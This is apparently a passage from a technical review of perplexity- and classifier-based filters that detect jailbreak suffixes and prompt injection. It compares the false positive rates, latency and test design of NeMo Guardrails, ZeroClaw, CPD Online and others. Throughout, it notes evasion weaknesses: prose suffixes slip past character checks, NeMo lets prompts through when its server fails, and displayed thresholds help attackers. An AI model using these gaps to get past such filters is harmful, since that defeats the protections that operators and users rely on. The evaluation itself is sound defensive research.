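NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 prompts, so detecting 49 of them is not an independent test result. For new prompts from the same attack, the expected detection rate is $1-2/51$, or about 96%. The threshold corresponds to 7.5 nats per token, well above the 3.5 nats of the fluent suffix from the earlier examples.

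The false positive rate of 0.04% is more informative. The prompts used to measure it include real user messages from ToxicChat and 1,000 examples from the Dolly instruction dataset. NVIDIA warns that both tests give significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English. An operator who wants only the suffix test can set the first threshold above 3,419, the highest score of any non-jailbreak in NVIDIA's data. Otherwise, the two tests together will flag at least 7.44% of prompts like those in the dataset.

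In NVIDIA's recommended setup, which runs the filter on a separate server, the GPT-2 check takes an average of 2.06 seconds on a CPU and 0.12 seconds on a GPU. The CPU time is almost four times as long as LLaMA Guard takes on an H100, although the hardware and prompts differ.

If the filter's server is down or too slow, NeMo Guardrails lets the prompt through and returns no error to the calling program, though it logs the failure. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the server and add other checks that do not depend on an outside service.

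*feat(security): add opt-in perplexity adversarial suffix filter* describes a cruder filter in ZeroClaw, a program for running AI agents that people can message through services such as Telegram. The filter examines the last 64 characters of a message without using a language model. It measures how unusual the sequence of character types is and what share of the characters are punctuation, and it checks for strings that mix letters, digits and punctuation as GCG suffixes do. None of these checks would detect a suffix written in ordinary prose.

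The filter is off by default, and the developers recommend leaving it off unless an operator needs it. When it fires, it blocks the message and shows the sender the score and the threshold. This helps legitimate users adjust the settings, but it would also help an attacker. The documentation gives no error rates. One of the automated tests checks that the program blocks a message with a gibberish ending, but the test first lowers the perplexity threshold from 18 to 10 and the required share of punctuation from 20% to zero. Passing it does not show that the default settings would block the same message.

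### False positives on messages from real users

Researchers could measure false positives on real messages without a company's logs. Piet and colleagues assembled 19,650 benign prompts, covering February to December 2023, from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They used the prompts to test trained classifiers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, over 200 times lower than the estimate for CPD Online at its best-F1 threshold. No one seems to have published CPD Online's false positive rate on these prompts. If its rate were 0.1%, it would raise about 20 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate roughly.

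A detector's measured false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of benign prompts. Galinkin and Sablotny tested Meta's PromptGuard, a trained classifier, on three datasets. It flagged 2% of the non-jailbreaks in ToxicChat, 20% in their own test set and 51% in JailbreakHub, which comes from Reddit, Discord and similar places where people share prompts. Galinkin and Sablotny call false positive rates above a third unacceptable in production.

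The false positive rates of perplexity filters also vary. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 guardrail configurations on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and a whole-prompt perplexity filter had the lowest false positive rate. Its threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in another benchmark. Jain and colleagues (2023) set their threshold in much the same way, but their whole-prompt filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench requests are probably similar in style to the requests used to set the threshold, which would explain the better result. However, the *SoK* filter detected none of the prompts from eight of the nine attacks in the comparison, so it provided very little protection.

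Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. CPD Online's threshold could also become outdated if users start writing different prompts.

### Access to probabilities and changes to the system prompt

Many commercial services return only text, so their customers cannot compute surprisal or entropy from the model that answers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests its perplexity filter only on Llama-3-8B because the filter needs the model's internal values.

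A customer could compute the entropies with an open model instead. The matched benchmark is some evidence that this would work, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues scored the same user messages with all six models. Unless every suffix was optimized against all six, some detections came from a model the suffix did not target. But the customer would have to pay for a second model to read every prompt, and CPD Online would lose its main cost advantage over a small guard model.

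The company that runs the model has the token probabilities but may have thousands of business customers, each with its own system prompt. Each baseline takes little compute, but checking the threshold for each customer is harder because it requires benign prompts from that customer's users. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used one fixed system prompt per model, so they did not test whether a threshold tuned with one system prompt works with another. A system prompt that includes the date, the user's name or stored notes may change with every conversation.

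Long documents and languages other than English remain largely untested. With zero slack, false alarms become more likely as a prompt gets longer. The published tests do not break down CPD Online's false positives by length or language, although half the benign prompts in the main benchmark come from a multilingual dataset. The gating stream uses a sampling method that excluded Swahili and Finnish in its original test, so the stream probably lacks them too.

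### Text that agents retrieve

AI agents read emails, web pages and database records, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these. The tests of CPD Online did not include such text. Google DeepMind's test of a perplexity filter on Gemini used only spam as its benign examples.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured false positives on the text that tools return to agents. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without an attacker or a language model, so every output was certain to be benign. The 15 detectors, all trained classifiers, had false positive rates ranging from zero to over 90%, and their rates on ordinary text did not predict their rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of the tool outputs in one benchmark and 67% in the other. PIGuard scored a short message confirming a password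 change as almost certainly an attack.

Perplexity and entropy could both fail on the same text for different reasons. Tool outputs are often short records that mix names, dates and order numbers, which are hard to predict, with repeated field names, which are easy to predict. A baseline from a system prompt in ordinary prose may fit neither. Web pages are difficult even for much stronger detectors. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models but flagged 14% to 15% of benign pages.

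The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tool outputs in a task. Tasks in the first of Liu's benchmarks average 3.5 tool outputs, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the outputs but would have stopped 69% of the tasks. If CPD Online flagged 22% of benign outputs independently, it would stop about 58% of tasks of average length. To stop no more than 1% of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.3% per output.
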